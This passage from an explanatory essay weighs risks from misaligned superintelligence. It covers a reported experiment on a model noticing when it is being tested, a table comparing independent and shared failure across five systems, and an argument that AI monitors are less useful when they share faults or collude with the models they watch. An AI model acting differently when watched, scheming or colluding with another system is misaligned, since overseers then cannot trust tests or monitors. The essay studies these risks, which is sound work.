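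How often a misaligned system would pass the tests therefore matters a lot. Leike offers some evidence. His team removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He concludes that awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. This is reassuring about that model, but the same check might be harder to do on a more capable one.

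The table leaves out divergence because strong systems with varied goals could be mostly safe or mostly dangerous. If goals diverge, the risk estimate should stay closer to its starting value of 38%.

### One system or many

The risk discussed so far is from a single superintelligence, but there may be several. Whether they tend to go wrong together is a separate question from whether intelligence predicts goals. Five copies of one model would all have the same goals even if intelligence and goals were unrelated in general. And if capable systems were usually benign, each could still go wrong independently of the others.

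Suppose there are five systems, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned:

| | At least one misaligned | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome is independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| All share one outcome | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, people are much safer when all five systems share one outcome. But if the aligned systems can stop the misaligned ones, independent outcomes are much safer, because all five would hardly ever fail together.

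A commenter on Cooper's post worried that developers might start a thousand AIs safely and then the 1,042nd might go wrong. If each of 1,042 systems had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was, compared with one in a thousand if they were all aligned or all misaligned together.

A reader of Leike's post was more worried about shared failures. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, they might all make the same subtle errors, with no independent researcher to notice them. These errors would be hard to isolate because a researcher makes small judgements at every stage, such as which results to plot and which patterns deserve attention.

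According to Barak, perhaps the best news in AI safety so far is that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, so people can use some models to monitor others. This works best if the monitor doesn't share the faults of the model it watches. If developers repeat a training method that has worked, any particular system is less likely to be misaligned, but if one is, its monitor is more likely to be misaligned too.
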